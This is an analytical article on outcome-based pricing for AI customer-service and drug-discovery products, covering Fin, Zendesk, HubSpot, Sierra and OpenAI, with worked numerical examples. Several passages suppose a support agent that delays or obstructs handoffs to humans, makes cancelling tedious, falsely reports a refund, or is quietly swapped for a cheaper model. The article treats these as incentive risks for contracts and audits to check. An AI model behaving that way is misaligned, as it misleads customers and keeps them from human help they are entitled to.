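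Drug companies that disliked the terms could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers. They would have to pay for hardware and engineers, but they could keep their data in-house and owe OpenAI nothing if a drug succeeded. They could also pay for a specialized model. GSK, for example, has a non-exclusive licence for a biology model from Noetik, according to DCVC, a venture capital firm.

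### Customers who would rather pay later

Royalties make more sense for a small company that is short of cash. It may have one promising drug and too little money to develop it, so paying OpenAI only if the drug sells could be attractive even at a high expected cost. OpenAI could also spread the risk over many companies. A single drug with a 10% chance of approval has a 90% chance of earning OpenAI nothing, but with 20 such drugs, if their outcomes are independent, the chance of earning nothing is only 12%.

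Postponing a $450,000 AI bill would do little for a start-up that still had to find many millions for trials. It would have a much better reason to ask OpenAI to wait for payment if the AI work cost $5 million, and Altman had in mind research with AI costs on that larger scale. On the assumptions above, a royalty of about 2.3% would cover the $5 million.

OpenAI would have to choose these customers carefully. A start-up that knows its drug is promising would rather pay cash than give up a royalty, while one with doubts would be glad to share the risk. OpenAI could therefore end up with the weaker projects unless it learned to judge drugs the way a biotech investor does.

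OpenAI would also be lending computing power that it could sell immediately, and which Friar called "the scarcest resource in AI" in a January post. The company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It can afford a few long bets on drugs, but it has to pay its computing bills well before any royalties arrive, which may be in 2038.

### Owning part of the business

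OpenAI already has a simpler way to profit from drug discovery, through its investment in Chai Discovery, a start-up that began in OpenAI's offices. Chai licenses its models to drugmakers and has no drugs of its own. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026) reports that Chai signed six drugmakers in nine months and was valued at $3.8 billion in July. If Chai does well, OpenAI's shares in it gain value, and nobody has to work out which model contributed to which drug.

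Chai's success also casts some doubt on the need for royalties. The industry has long believed that drugmakers will pay only a limited amount for software and that owning part of a drug is much more lucrative. Joshua Meier, a co-founder of Chai, thinks AI is now valuable enough to change that. Chai's customers can also test the product themselves. Before signing, GSK chose the targets, had Chai's model design proteins for them, and made and tested the designs in its own laboratory.

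In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose agents help drug companies monitor studies and spot delays. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, reports that OpenAI will add the technology to Rosalind. The purchase brings OpenAI closer to the slow and expensive part of drug development that Albergotti described, but OpenAI is still selling tools.

Anthropic has gone further than sharing in customers' discoveries. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that the company bought two small biotech companies this year and announced its own drug-discovery work in October. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a leading AI company to buy an entire pharmaceutical company in 2027. An AI company that owned a drug outright would keep all the profit without having to prove its model's contribution, but it would also have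 to pay for the trials, including those of drugs that failed.

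## Fin: 99 cents for each resolved conversation

Intercom, a maker of customer-support software, began charging by results in 2023, when it launched an AI agent called Fin at 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved. The price has not changed, and the company still charges nothing for a failed attempt. It renamed itself Fin on 12 May 2026, according to Hercules Capital. Unlike OpenAI, it has published its definition of success. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, has said that it lost money on each resolution at first.

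A business's total bill can exceed 99 cents per resolution. A business that uses Fin with another company's support software pays at least $49 a month, according to Fin's pricing page. That covers 50 resolutions, and unused ones expire at the end of the month. A business with 100 resolutions pays $98.50 (the page's example gives $99.50, apparently by mistake), while one with five pays $9.80 for each. Businesses that use Intercom's own support software have no minimum for Fin, but they pay for their employees' seats.

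### What counts as a resolution

After Fin gives an answer, the 99-cent charge applies in two cases. In a "confirmed resolution", the person asking for help replies with something like "Ok thanks". In an "assumed resolution", the person leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence counts as leaving. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the charge as due only when the person confirms that the answer worked, but Fin's terms also apply it to assumed resolutions.

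The terms also rule out some easy ways to inflate the bill. The company charges nothing when Fin only replies to a greeting or asks a clarifying question that nobody answers. It can charge only once per conversation, however many questions Fin resolves. If the person later returns to the same conversation for more help, the company cancels the charge, even if the next billing period has begun.

Suppose a subscriber asks an internet provider why the monthly price has gone up. Fin explains, the subscriber closes the chat, and a day later the provider owes 99 cents. The provider no longer owes the charge if the subscriber reopens the chat a week later to say the bill is still wrong, but apparently still owes it if the subscriber phones instead, because the terms mention only a return to the same conversation.

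Some conversations that Fin hands over to a human also cost 99 cents. Intercom changed its billing term from "resolution" to "outcome", which includes a "procedure handoff". A procedure is a set of steps that the business writes for Fin, such as collecting the details of a damaged parcel before an employee approves the refund. The business pays if Fin completes the steps and hands over as planned, but not if it hands over because the person asked for a human or seemed frustrated.

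This is reasonable, but it means a resolution can cost more than the advertised 99 cents. If Fin resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations and makes 100 planned handoffs, the bill is $693, or about $1.16 per resolution. The business also pays the employees who finish the 100 conversations Fin hands off.

*Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page by Sher, describes a less reasonable charge. A business can have Fin collect more information from people who ask for a human. If a person then stops replying without providing the information, Fin counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. On the same page, the company promises never to charge when a person has explicitly asked for a human.

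### People who give up

A customer who stops replying may have found the answer useful or may have given up. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, by the competitor My AskAI, points out that even a silent exit costs the business 99 cents and that Intercom's own model determines which conversations count as resolved. BTW Media argues that buyers have to audit the definition themselves and check how often customers come back unhappy.

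The company accepts part of the objection, confirming in its help pages that the business pays if a frustrated person leaves after an answer. It replies that Fin hands the conversation to a human, free of charge, when it detects frustration, and that a business can add its own rules to make these handoffs more likely.

That helps with people who show their annoyance, but not with those who quietly give up or who believe a wrong answer and leave satisfied. The company also earns 99 cents when Fin fails to detect someone's frustration and nothing when Fin detects it, so its short-term interest conflicts with the buyer's. Charging only for confirmed resolutions would instead undercount them, since many people get a good answer and never say so. Zendesk, a competitor, has a second AI model check whether a conversation was resolved.

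Fin's help pages don't give the split between confirmed and assumed resolutions. A business can work it out by opening the conversations that led to charges, and Sher explains how to do this. Reading a random sample of a few hundred would give a decent estimate of how many people Fin really helped.

The overcharge is probably a smaller problem than the false count. Suppose Fin counts 760 of 1,000 conversations as resolved and charges $752.40, but one in five of those customers had given up. The business has paid about $150 for 152 failures, and each of the 608 real resolutions has cost it $1.24, which is still cheap. But if just two of the 152 cancelled subscriptions worth $100 each in profit, the business would lose more than it overpaid. It might not notice, because its reports would show the two conversations as successes.

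### From a loss to a profit

Intercom had a working prototype within six weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Intercom rose from the ashes by betting everything on AI*. When it released Fin a few months later, each resolution cost the company around $1.20. TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing an interview McCabe gave that May, reports that Intercom deliberately accepted a loss of about 21 cents per resolution.

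McCabe explained the reasoning on Lenny's Podcast in August 2025. "I always believe that pricing should come from value and not from costs," he said, as quoted by Lenny Distilled. "The cost is our problem." A price of $1.50 would have covered the cost at launch, but Intercom would have been charging businesses more for an agent that still failed most of the time.

By May 2025 McCabe was describing the margins as "very, very healthy", without giving a figure. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, a podcast from around August 2025, attributes this to a higher success rate and cheaper computing. Fin was then resolving 65% of conversations, up from less than 35% at launch.

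If Fin resolved 35% of conversations at launch and the $1.20 included the cost of failures, each attempt cost roughly 42 cents. The table shows how the profit on 1,000 conversations would change as the success rate rose. The last two rows also assume that the cost of an attempt halved, which is an invented figure.

| Success rate | Cost per attempt | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
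| 35% | 42 cents | $346.50 | $420 | –$73.50 | –21% |
| 65% | 42 cents | $643.50 | $420 | $223.50 | 35% |
| 65% | 21 cents | $643.50 | $210 | $433.50 | 67% |
| 76% | 21 cents | $752.40 | $210 | $542.40 | 72% |

On these assumptions, the higher success rate would have made Fin profitable even if computing had never become cheaper. Some buyers can also be much more profitable than others. At 42 cents an attempt, the company would lose money on any business where Fin resolved fewer than 42% of conversations, for example because the business's help articles were out of date. That business would still pay only 99 cents per resolution, so other customers would in effect subsidize it.

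Most of the improvement came from finding and ranking the right information for each question, and from better prompts and workflows. Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4 had already been intelligent enough for most support work, and that newer models had added only a few percentage points. Reid's team tested changes on live conversations because some that had looked good in offline tests did worse with real people. The team cared about differences as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

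Intercom launched its own model, Apex, on 26 March 2026, according to Skila AI's *This $0.99 AI Agent Just Replaced a $50K Support Team* (2026). Fin first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and later on Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web's *Salesforce acquires Fin, the Intercom-born support-AI firm, for $3.6bn* describes Apex as a way to reduce dependence on those companies' models. Intercom claims that Apex resolves support conversations better than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Skila AI names the models it beat as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, and both companies have since released successors.

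Fin was already profitable by 2025, so Apex can't be what first made it profitable, though it may have widened the margin since. Apex also shows a risk for OpenAI as a supplier. A company that earns a fixed 99 cents per resolved conversation keeps whatever it saves on computing, so it has a strong reason to replace an expensive general model with a cheaper one of its own.

McCabe expects companies with substantial products built on AI models to keep margins like those of older software firms, which earned about 80% while renting their computing from Amazon. At 99 cents a resolution, an 80% margin would require costs below 20 cents. McCabe expects sellers that add little to someone else's model to have to cut their prices sharply as models get cheaper.

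### Growth and savings

The company now puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%. An earlier GTMnow Newsletter interview with Intercom's Archana Agrawal gave it as 67% and mentioned a million-dollar guarantee behind the agent's results. Rates differ widely between businesses. In 2025 Intercom's own support team had a higher rate than the average customer but a much lower one than the best.

Fin was resolving nearly 2 million conversations a week in March 2026, according to Skila AI. At 99 cents each, that would be about $103 million a year, though the true figure may be lower because businesses with many conversations can negotiate a different price. The GTMnow Newsletter says Fin grew from $1 million to nearly $100 million, presumably in annualized revenue.

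At this scale, Reid's concern with tenths of a percentage point makes financial sense. An extra tenth would produce between 2,600 and 3,000 more resolutions a week, worth roughly $140,000 a year at the list price, with almost no extra computing.

Fin put Intercom's older business at risk, because Intercom sold seats to support teams and Fin makes some of those seats less necessary. Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing* reports that Intercom's growth slowed to 10% in 2023 as those teams got smaller. Intercom kept charging for seats and added the 99-cent fee, and Sacra estimates that its total revenue reached $343 million in 2024. A business that buys Fin can still need Intercom's inbox, ticketing and reports for the conversations that reach employees, so Intercom doesn't lose all of those seats.

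Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the cost of a resolution by a human at roughly $10 to $15, more than ten times Fin's price. But a business saves the difference only if it spends less on staff. In 2025 most support teams had more work than they could handle, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and Fin generally let them help more people and hire more slowly instead of cutting jobs. A business in that position may get much better support for its money even if its total costs don't fall.

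### $9.99 for a sales lead

Fin can also talk to potential customers. The business sets the conditions that make someone a promising prospect, such as a minimum company size. The business pays $9.99 if Fin finds that a person meets them and directs the person to the next step, such as a sales call or a free trial, and 99 cents if Fin finds that the person doesn't meet them.

The two conversations might use about the same amount of computing, but one costs the business ten times as much. This fits McCabe's view that price should be based on value, since a promising prospect could become a paying customer, while rejecting an unpromising one only saves a salesperson some time.

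The fee is only loosely tied to a lead's value, though. It is $9.99 whether the prospect might spend $100 or $100,000, and the business pays it even if the prospect never buys. In the terms used earlier, a qualified lead is a completed task and a sale is a business result. If Fin talks to 100 prospects and qualifies 20, the bill is $279. If two of those 20 buy, the business has paid $139.50 for each new customer.

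Fin doesn't take a share of later sales either. When it recommends running shoes to an online shopper, it charges 99 cents for a resolution and nothing more if the shopper buys them. The company therefore avoids arguments over whether the shopper would have bought the shoes anyway.

The higher fee also gives the company $9 more for accepting a prospect than for rejecting one. A condition like "more than 50 employees" leaves little room for interpretation, but one like "seriously interested" leaves a lot. Businesses can at least look up which conversations Fin counted as qualified and compare them with what their salespeople found.

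### The sale to Salesforce

On 15 June 2026 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). It expected to complete the purchase in its last financial quarter, which starts in November, but did so on 10 September. *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Fin is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs and will keep serving its existing customers. Salesforce (2026) counts more than 30,000 of them.

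Salesforce paid about 36 times the $100 million or so that Fin seems to earn in a year, but that also bought the older software business. The price was a little over ten times Sacra's estimate of the whole company's 2024 revenue.

Salesforce already had its own AI agents, called Agentforce. The Next Web explains the purchase as a way to gain speed, because a business can have Fin working within days, while Agentforce is easier to customize but takes longer to set up. Salesforce has since agreed to buy Cresta, another customer-service automation firm, for $2.7 billion, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

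About a year before the sale, McCabe told The Cognitive Revolution that Salesforce would probably catch up eventually, but that large, established companies would generally struggle to overtake newer AI firms that had gained momentum. He explained the sale by saying that Salesforce could bring Fin to far more businesses than the company could have reached alone. Salesforce did not mention a change to the 99-cent price in either of its announcements, but it has charged for its own agents in quite different ways.

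## Zendesk: deciding whether a conversation was resolved

Zendesk, which competes with Fin in customer-support software, also charges for each conversation that its AI agent resolves. Fin can charge when a person stops replying, but Zendesk has a second AI model read the conversation first. If that model finds that the AI agent satisfied the request, Zendesk counts the conversation as a "verified resolution" and charges the business for it. This should prevent some wrong charges, though Zendesk also runs the second model.

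### From the last message to the bill

Suppose a subscriber tells an internet provider's AI agent about a double charge. According to Zendesk, the conversation then goes through these steps:

1. The agent tries to solve the problem. If it hands the conversation to an employee, this is an "assisted escalation", which is free even if the agent did useful work first.
2. If the agent answers and the subscriber asks for nothing more, Zendesk waits until 72 hours have passed without a follow-up.
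3. A language model reads the text of the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the request.
4. If the conversation passes, the provider pays for a verified resolution. If it fails, it is a "contained resolution", which is free.

Zendesk also applies fixed rules to confirm that the conversation was a genuine support request and that the agent handled all of it. It doesn't charge for small talk. The model checks the conversation after a 72-hour period, not within it as TNW reported. Díaz (2026), in *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, found that Zendesk's pages are inconsistent about whether the 72 hours start with the first message or the last activity.

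The documentation mentions only the text of the conversation as evidence for the model. Some failures are easy to detect from the text. Zendesk criticizes other companies for charging when a person reports a double charge, the AI replies "Let me look into that", and the chat times out. A model can easily detect that nobody fixed the problem. Detecting a failure is much harder if the agent replies that it has refunded the money and that the refund will arrive within ten days. The conversation looks successful, and the 72 hours end before the subscriber can know whether the refund worked. Zendesk promises never to charge for abandoned chats, but it can keep that promise only if the text shows that the person gave up.

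Zendesk introduced these categories on 18 May 2026, but the check is older. Zendesk told businesses in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that they would "continue to be billed only for Verified resolutions". Under its rules from August 2024, an AI check already applied to chatbots, but some automatic email replies counted as resolutions if nobody responded for 72 hours, which could happen because the business's own employees were slow. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reported that the AI had not really resolved about 30% of the roughly 100 tickets they tested. In May 2026, Zendesk stopped charging for one type of automatic reply.

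Zendesk also changed the automation rate on its dashboard to include contained resolutions. If 500 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 100 are contained, the rate is now 60% instead of 50%, but the business still pays for 500. Estimating the bill from the new rate therefore gives too high a figure.

### Zendesk's price and HubSpot's

TNW put the price at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 for businesses that commit to a volume in advance. Zendesk's listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace gives $1.50 per automated resolution, but buyers have to ask for a private offer. Other published estimates deserve some caution because Díaz traced most of them to Zendesk's competitors, who were citing one another. Díaz's employer also competes with Zendesk, as the review discloses. Zendesk has not published the new prices it plans to introduce for its categories, but has promised 30 days' notice.

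Each plan includes an allowance of $2 to $10 per employee seat per month, up to $5,000 a year. A team with 25 seats at $5 each gets $125 a month, enough for 83 resolutions at $1.50. After that, Zendesk charges for each resolution unless the business has chosen to pause the AI agent at the limit. One commenter on a Zendesk page worried that a competitor could run up a huge bill by starting thousands of scripted chats. Pausing at the limit would cap the bill, but the competitor could then shut down the agent by using up the allowance.

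HubSpot, which sells marketing, sales and support software, charges much less. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* reports that since 14 April 2026 HubSpot has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation, instead of $1 for every conversation its agent handled. A conversation counts as resolved if the agent completes it without handing it to a human. HubSpot typically treats a conversation as complete after a period of inactivity. It also charges $1 for each sales lead its AI recommends contacting, whether or not the lead buys anything.

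HubSpot's definition is looser than Zendesk's, but its price per conversation is a third of Zendesk's $1.50, so it would cost as much only if it counted three conversations for every one Zendesk verified. HubSpot may therefore be better for a business that only wants a low bill, while Zendesk's check is more worth paying for if the business uses the count to find out how many people it helped. The Pricing Conundrum doubts that even this check can tell a satisfied shopper from one who quietly goes to a competitor.

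### Two kinds of mistake

The judging model can pass a conversation that the agent did not resolve, or reject one that the agent did. The first mistake costs the business money and the second costs Zendesk money. The table shows 100,000 conversations, of which the agent truly resolved 60,000, with a judge that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. The error rates are invented because Díaz found no published figure for the accuracy of Zendesk's judge.

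| | Truly resolved | Not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 57,000 correct charges | 2,000 wrong charges |
| Judge rejects it | 3,000 missed charges | 38,000 correctly free |

At $1.50 each, the 2,000 wrong charges cost the business $3,000, and the 3,000 missed charges cost Zendesk $4,500. The total bill is $88,500, which is $1,500 less than with a perfect judge. So a business can be wrongly charged thousands of times and still pay too little overall.

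The example probably overstates the wrong charges, because many of the 40,000 failures would go to an employee and never reach the judge. If 25,000 went to an employee, the judge would evaluate only the other 15,000 and pass 750 of them, resulting in $1,125 of wrong charges.

The same judge would get a larger share of charges wrong for a business whose agent performs badly. In the table, about 3% of the charges are wrong. If the agent had actually resolved only 20,000 of the 100,000 conversations, the judge would correctly pass 19,000 and wrongly pass 4,000, so 17% of the charges would be wrong. So a business can't tell how far to trust its bill from the judge's accuracy alone.

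### When the seller runs the judge

Zendesk earns $1.50 from each conversation its judge passes, so it has a financial reason to make the judge lenient. Raising the share of failures that pass from 5% to 10% would add another $3,000 to the bill in the table, and the business would have trouble noticing. Díaz found no outside audit of the judge. There is no evidence that Zendesk has made it lenient on purpose, and businesses that caught it doing so might leave. Honest mistakes can also inflate the count of resolutions. Zendesk's *Question about adjustments to my automated resolution usage* describes a technical error that did this in some accounts. The company corrected the count and said that no invoices were affected.

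A business can check the judge by reading a sample of the conversations. In May, Zendesk began listing the individual tickets included in the count (Zendesk, 2026), and in August it added a way to export the data (Zendesk, *Announcing new export and filtering options for the Resolution dashboards*, 2026). The conversation log also records why the judge considered a conversation resolved.

Suppose the business in the table reads 400 of its 59,000 verified conversations and finds that the agent did not resolve 14 of them. That is 3.5%, give or take about two percentage points, and suggests an overcharge of roughly $3,100. The reading costs about $670 at two minutes per conversation and $50 an hour. A contract could let the business deduct the estimated overcharge from the whole bill, although Zendesk would reasonably want to sample the rejected conversations too. The reviewer should also check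 the subscriber's account, because someone who reads only the text can miss a false promise of a refund, just as the judge can.

Reviewers can examine some cases more closely than others. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses contracts in which the buyer starts with a cheap check and pays for a more accurate one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. In customer support, the cheap check might be whether the subscriber contacted the company again within a month, by any channel. An employee would then investigate the cases in which the subscriber did.

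Fines can make even rare audits effective, and *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* includes both in its model of outcome-based pricing. If an auditor examines one charge in 100, the fine must be at least $150 to deter a seller that gains $1.50 from a deliberate wrong charge. In theory, one audit in 10,000 with a $15,000 fine would work equally well and cost far less. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues find a similar problem with bonuses. In their model, a buyer can keep promising larger payments after an inspection while inspecting less and less often. One of their solutions is to let an inspection lower the payment but never raise it above what the seller would have received without one.

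A right to reverse charges would be simpler, but it would give the business a reason to reverse valid ones. The contract could limit this by requiring evidence, such as a second complaint about the same problem. Zendesk says a business that disagrees with a category must currently contact customer support, but its instructions give no criteria or deadline for a decision. Five minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour costs more than $4, so disputing a single $1.50 charge isn't worth it. Deleting the ticket doesn't cancel the charge.

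The two companies could also hire an outside judge. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests using an AI judge to give a pass or fail verdict. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, would then pay or withhold the fee based on that verdict. This would remove Zendesk's control over the verdict, but the judge would need access to private conversations and would make its own mistakes. It would also need the refund records to do much better than Zendesk's model.

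Large customers may be able to negotiate some of these protections. Kirkpatrick (2026) reports in *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents & Outcome Pricing to Upend Service Models* that Zendesk adapts its definitions and prices to individual companies, and warns that outcome-based pricing could backfire if customers can't audit the results.

### The incentive to avoid a human

Even if the judge made no mistakes, Zendesk would have a reason to design an agent that keeps trying for too long before handing a conversation to an employee. Zendesk (2026) excludes these escalations from verified resolutions by default, so the company earns nothing from them.

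Suppose another attempt to resolve a conversation costs the seller 10 cents, and the business pays the seller $1.50 if it succeeds. The seller profits on average if the attempt has at least a 7% chance of working. Suppose also that handing the conversation over immediately costs the business $6 in employee time, and that a failed attempt before the handover adds $3 in lost goodwill. Another attempt is then worthwhile for the business only if the chance of success is above 40%. When the chance is between 7% and 40%, the seller profits from an attempt that the business would rather avoid.

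Zendesk's rules partly limit this, because a conversation doesn't count as a verified resolution if the person asks for a human. Ignoring the request therefore doesn't earn the fee, but the agent can still make asking difficult or keep talking to someone who doesn't know that a human is available. A contract can require a visible way to reach an employee and can list subjects, such as suspected fraud, that the agent must hand over immediately.

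Another solution is to pay for good handovers, as Fin's customers already do. BTW Media's *Zendesk's resolution test* points out that an agent can save employees work by collecting an order number, choosing the right team and explaining why a human is needed. If the seller in the example received 40 cents for an immediate handover, it would try again only if the chance of success were above 33%, which is close to the business's own threshold. If the fee were too high, the agent would hand over conversations it could easily have resolved.

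### Paying on an imperfect test

A seller paid by results also chooses which model does the work, and the buyer usually can't see the choice. Economists call this moral hazard. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, work out how much a buyer must pay to make the better model the more profitable choice when payment depends on an imperfect test. With two models and a fee paid only for a pass, the smallest sufficient fee is:

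fee = difference in cost ÷ (1 − false positives − false negatives)

Here a false positive is work by the cheaper model that passes, and a false negative is work by the better model that fails. These differ from the judge's mistakes in the earlier table, because the cheaper model may have resolved the conversation. The denominator is the difference between the two models' pass rates.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol cost 40 cents and 8 cents an attempt in the earlier examples, a difference of 32 cents. If Astra passes 80% of the time and Sol 50%, the fee must be at least 32 cents ÷ 0.30, or $1.07, for the seller to prefer Astra. An unreliable judge raises that minimum. If those were the true success rates, but the judge failed 5% of good results and passed 5% of bad ones, the measured gap would shrink from 30 points to 27 and the minimum fee would rise to $1.19.

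A seller paid $1.50 per resolution would choose Astra only if it passed at least 21 percentage points more often than Sol. But a business that spends $6 on every failure benefits from Astra once the gap exceeds the five points calculated earlier. If the gap is between 5 and 21 points, the seller would use Sol because it is cheaper, even though Astra would save more than it cost.

Saig and colleagues also calculated payments for two coding benchmarks using three Llama models of different sizes. The easier benchmark required higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together. When the buyer knew only a range for the seller's costs, payments had to rise by about 15%.

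Paying per success works even less well if the buyer stops after the first success. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that the seller then receives one payment however many attempts it makes, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. In the paper's example from an agent benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per attempt. The seller would therefore use Sonnet, and the buyer would have to wait through more failures.

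Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because a buyer who leaves after the first failure never pays. Velasevic and colleagues instead base the payment on how strongly the whole record of successes and failures points to the better model. Their contract keeps the better model profitable no matter when the buyer leaves, but a finance department would find the bill much harder to check than one charging $1.50 per resolution.

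## Sierra: a price negotiated for each kind of result

Sierra negotiates with each customer over what counts as a result and what it costs, whereas Fin charges nearly every business the same 99 cents. Sierra sells AI customer-service agents to large companies, including almost half of the Fortune 50, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra and founded it with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive.

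### What the contracts pay for

Taylor described the typical contract in *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models*, a talk hosted by Sequoia Capital, one of Sierra's investors. The median customer pays an agreed rate each time the agent resolves an issue on its own, and nothing if it has to hand over to a person.

In a December 2024 post, Sierra listed other results it could charge for, such as a saved cancellation (a subscriber asks to leave but stays) or an upsell (a customer buys something more expensive). Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a funding announcement from November, adds a loan originated, a driver onboarded and an insurance claim paid. The exact wording would matter in a contract, because if Sierra earned a fee only for claims paid, it would earn nothing for rejecting a fraudulent one.

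Sierra also distinguishes easy resolutions, such as a quick answer, from hard ones, such as a problem that would normally take a technical specialist 20 minutes on the phone. Sacra's *Sierra vs Decagon* puts the price at about $1.50 per resolution. Sierra does not seem to have confirmed this outside estimate, and actual prices may vary widely. For example, a customer paying $1 for each easy resolution and $3.50 for each hard one would pay $1.50 on average if a fifth of its resolutions were hard.

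Sierra promises not to charge for unresolved or escalated conversations "in most cases", without explaining the exceptions. In *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, Morgan asks what happens when an agent completes 90% of a task before handing it over. Under Sierra's usual terms, the customer pays nothing for that work, as with Zendesk. Morgan also asks who decides whether a result was good enough. Sierra says it agrees clear criteria with the customer in advance, but doesn't say who applies them to each conversation.

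### Improving the agent after launch

Sierra adjusts a new agent repeatedly in its first weeks and then keeps improving it. Taylor contrasts this with older business software, where the seller often moved on while other firms spent six months or a year installing the product.

Suppose a customer has a million conversations a month and pays $1.50 per resolution. Raising the success rate from 60% to 65% would earn Sierra another $75,000 a month, enough to pay three engineers $250,000 a year each. A seller that charged per conversation would earn nothing extra. For a customer with 20,000 conversations a month, the same improvement would earn Sierra only $1,500 a month, so it has good reason to prefer large customers. Sacra's *Sierra* warns that assigning engineers to each customer could reduce Sierra's margins as it grows.

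### Why Sierra charges for some contacts by volume

Some Sierra agents only greet callers and route them to the right department. Sierra may charge for these by the number of conversations, whatever the outcome. A routing agent hands over every caller even when it works perfectly, so Sierra would earn nothing from it under a contract that made all handovers free.

Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), a post from June, gives a more general rule. Outcome-based pricing works only if the software is highly autonomous and the result is clearly attributable to it. Otherwise the two sides face "an endless debate". Sierra illustrates this with a grid from Madhavan Ramanujam's *Charging for Intelligence*:

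| | Result hard to attribute to the software | Result easy to attribute to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software does the work | Usage (OpenAI's API, Amazon's cloud) | Outcomes (Sierra) |
| People do most of the work | Seats (traditional business software) | Seats plus usage (Cursor, a coding tool) |

OpenAI's place in the grid depends on what it sells. A retained subscriber is hard to trace to one API call, but if OpenAI supplies a complete support agent, a resolved conversation is as easy to attribute as one of Sierra's. This may be why the deals The Information reported in August involved customer support.

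Sierra hasn't published a formula for mixing the two methods. Sacra reports that Sierra negotiates the mix with each customer, typically charging by volume for routine contacts and by outcome for more complex ones. The customer's purchasing rules may also matter, since Sequoia Capital's summary of Taylor's talk notes that they sometimes make a subscription more suitable than usage-based pricing.

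An invented example shows why a customer and Sierra might negotiate over which contacts count as routine. A bank receives a million calls a month. It pays 10 cents each, or $40,000, for the 400,000 that only need routing. The agent resolves 360,000 of the other 600,000 at $1.50 each, for $540,000. Suppose 100,000 of those resolutions are balance enquiries, which the agent almost never fails. Reclassifying them as routine would cut their cost from $150,000 to $10,000. The bank would then also pay for balance enquiries the agent failed to resolve, but there would be very few. At these prices, the bank should pay by volume for easy calls and by outcome for hard ones, while Sierra would prefer the reverse.

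In June, Sierra wrote that it was "not dogmatic" about outcome-based pricing and did some consumption-style work. In its November announcement, it claimed more flatly that it charges for outcomes, "not usage or tokens".

### When is a subscriber saved?

A saved cancellation is worth more to a company than most resolved conversations, but is harder to define. Taylor gives the example of a subscriber to SiriusXM, a radio company, who wants a better price because a promotional period has ended. Sierra hasn't published how long such a subscriber must stay for the cancellation to count as saved, so the figures below are invented.

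A radio company raises subscribers' price from $10 to $20 a month when their promotional rate ends, and 1,000 of them ask to cancel. Sierra's agent offers six more months at $10. If 600 accept and the fee is $10 per saved subscriber, Sierra earns $6,000.

A contract could count a subscriber as saved only after 90 days, but subscribers have little reason to leave while they are paying half price. If all 600 stayed for the six months and half left when the price returned to $20, a 90-day rule would count 600 saves and a seven-month rule would count 300. The longer rule measures the result better, but Sierra would have to wait seven months for its money. The company could instead pay at once and get a refund for anyone who left early, or pay a smaller fee for each month a subscriber stayed.

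Some subscribers would have stayed without a discount. If 300 of the 1,000 would have kept paying full price, they would have brought in $36,000 over six months, the same amount as the 600 who took the discount. After the discount ends, the company has 300 subscribers at full price, just as it would have had without the agent, so it has paid Sierra $6,000 for 600 saves and gained nothing. If 400 of the 600 stayed at full price after the discount instead of 300, the extra 100 would cover the fee in three months.

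Even when the company gains subscribers, the discount may be the main reason. To find out, the company could send a random share of cancellation requests through its old process while offering the same discount. If 55% of those subscribers accept and 60% accept from the agent, the agent has added about five percentage points. With only 1,000 requests in each group, the margin of error would be more than four points, so a useful test needs several thousand.

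The companies don't have to repeat this test for every bill. If it shows that the agent caused one in three of the counted saves, a company willing to pay $15 for each save the agent caused can offer $5 for each counted save. A negotiated flat fee can therefore account for customers who would have stayed anyway, at least until the agent's behaviour changes. That behaviour could well change, because a flat fee rewards Sierra for offering everyone the largest discount allowed, or for making it tedious to cancel. The contract could limit discounts, pay less for discounted saves and require an easy way to cancel.

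An upsell has a clearer outcome, since the customer either buys or doesn't. The company still has to consider whether the customer had called to upgrade anyway.

### Taylor's argument

Taylor compares Sierra's pricing to a sales commission, which pays a person for a job well done. In the June post, Sierra argues that charging for seats rewards a seller for adding seats, charging for consumption rewards it for increasing usage, and charging for outcomes rewards it for achieving the customer's goal. Sierra can therefore switch models or involve a person without changing what the customer pays for.

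This is a good argument when the result being paid for is close to the customer's goal. But the radio company wants profitable subscribers, and a counted save can be a poor substitute. Sales commissions have the same weakness, since a salesperson paid for each sale may give away too much to close one. Sierra also acknowledges that outcome-based pricing is more complex to operate, put into contracts and account for than charging by seat or by use.

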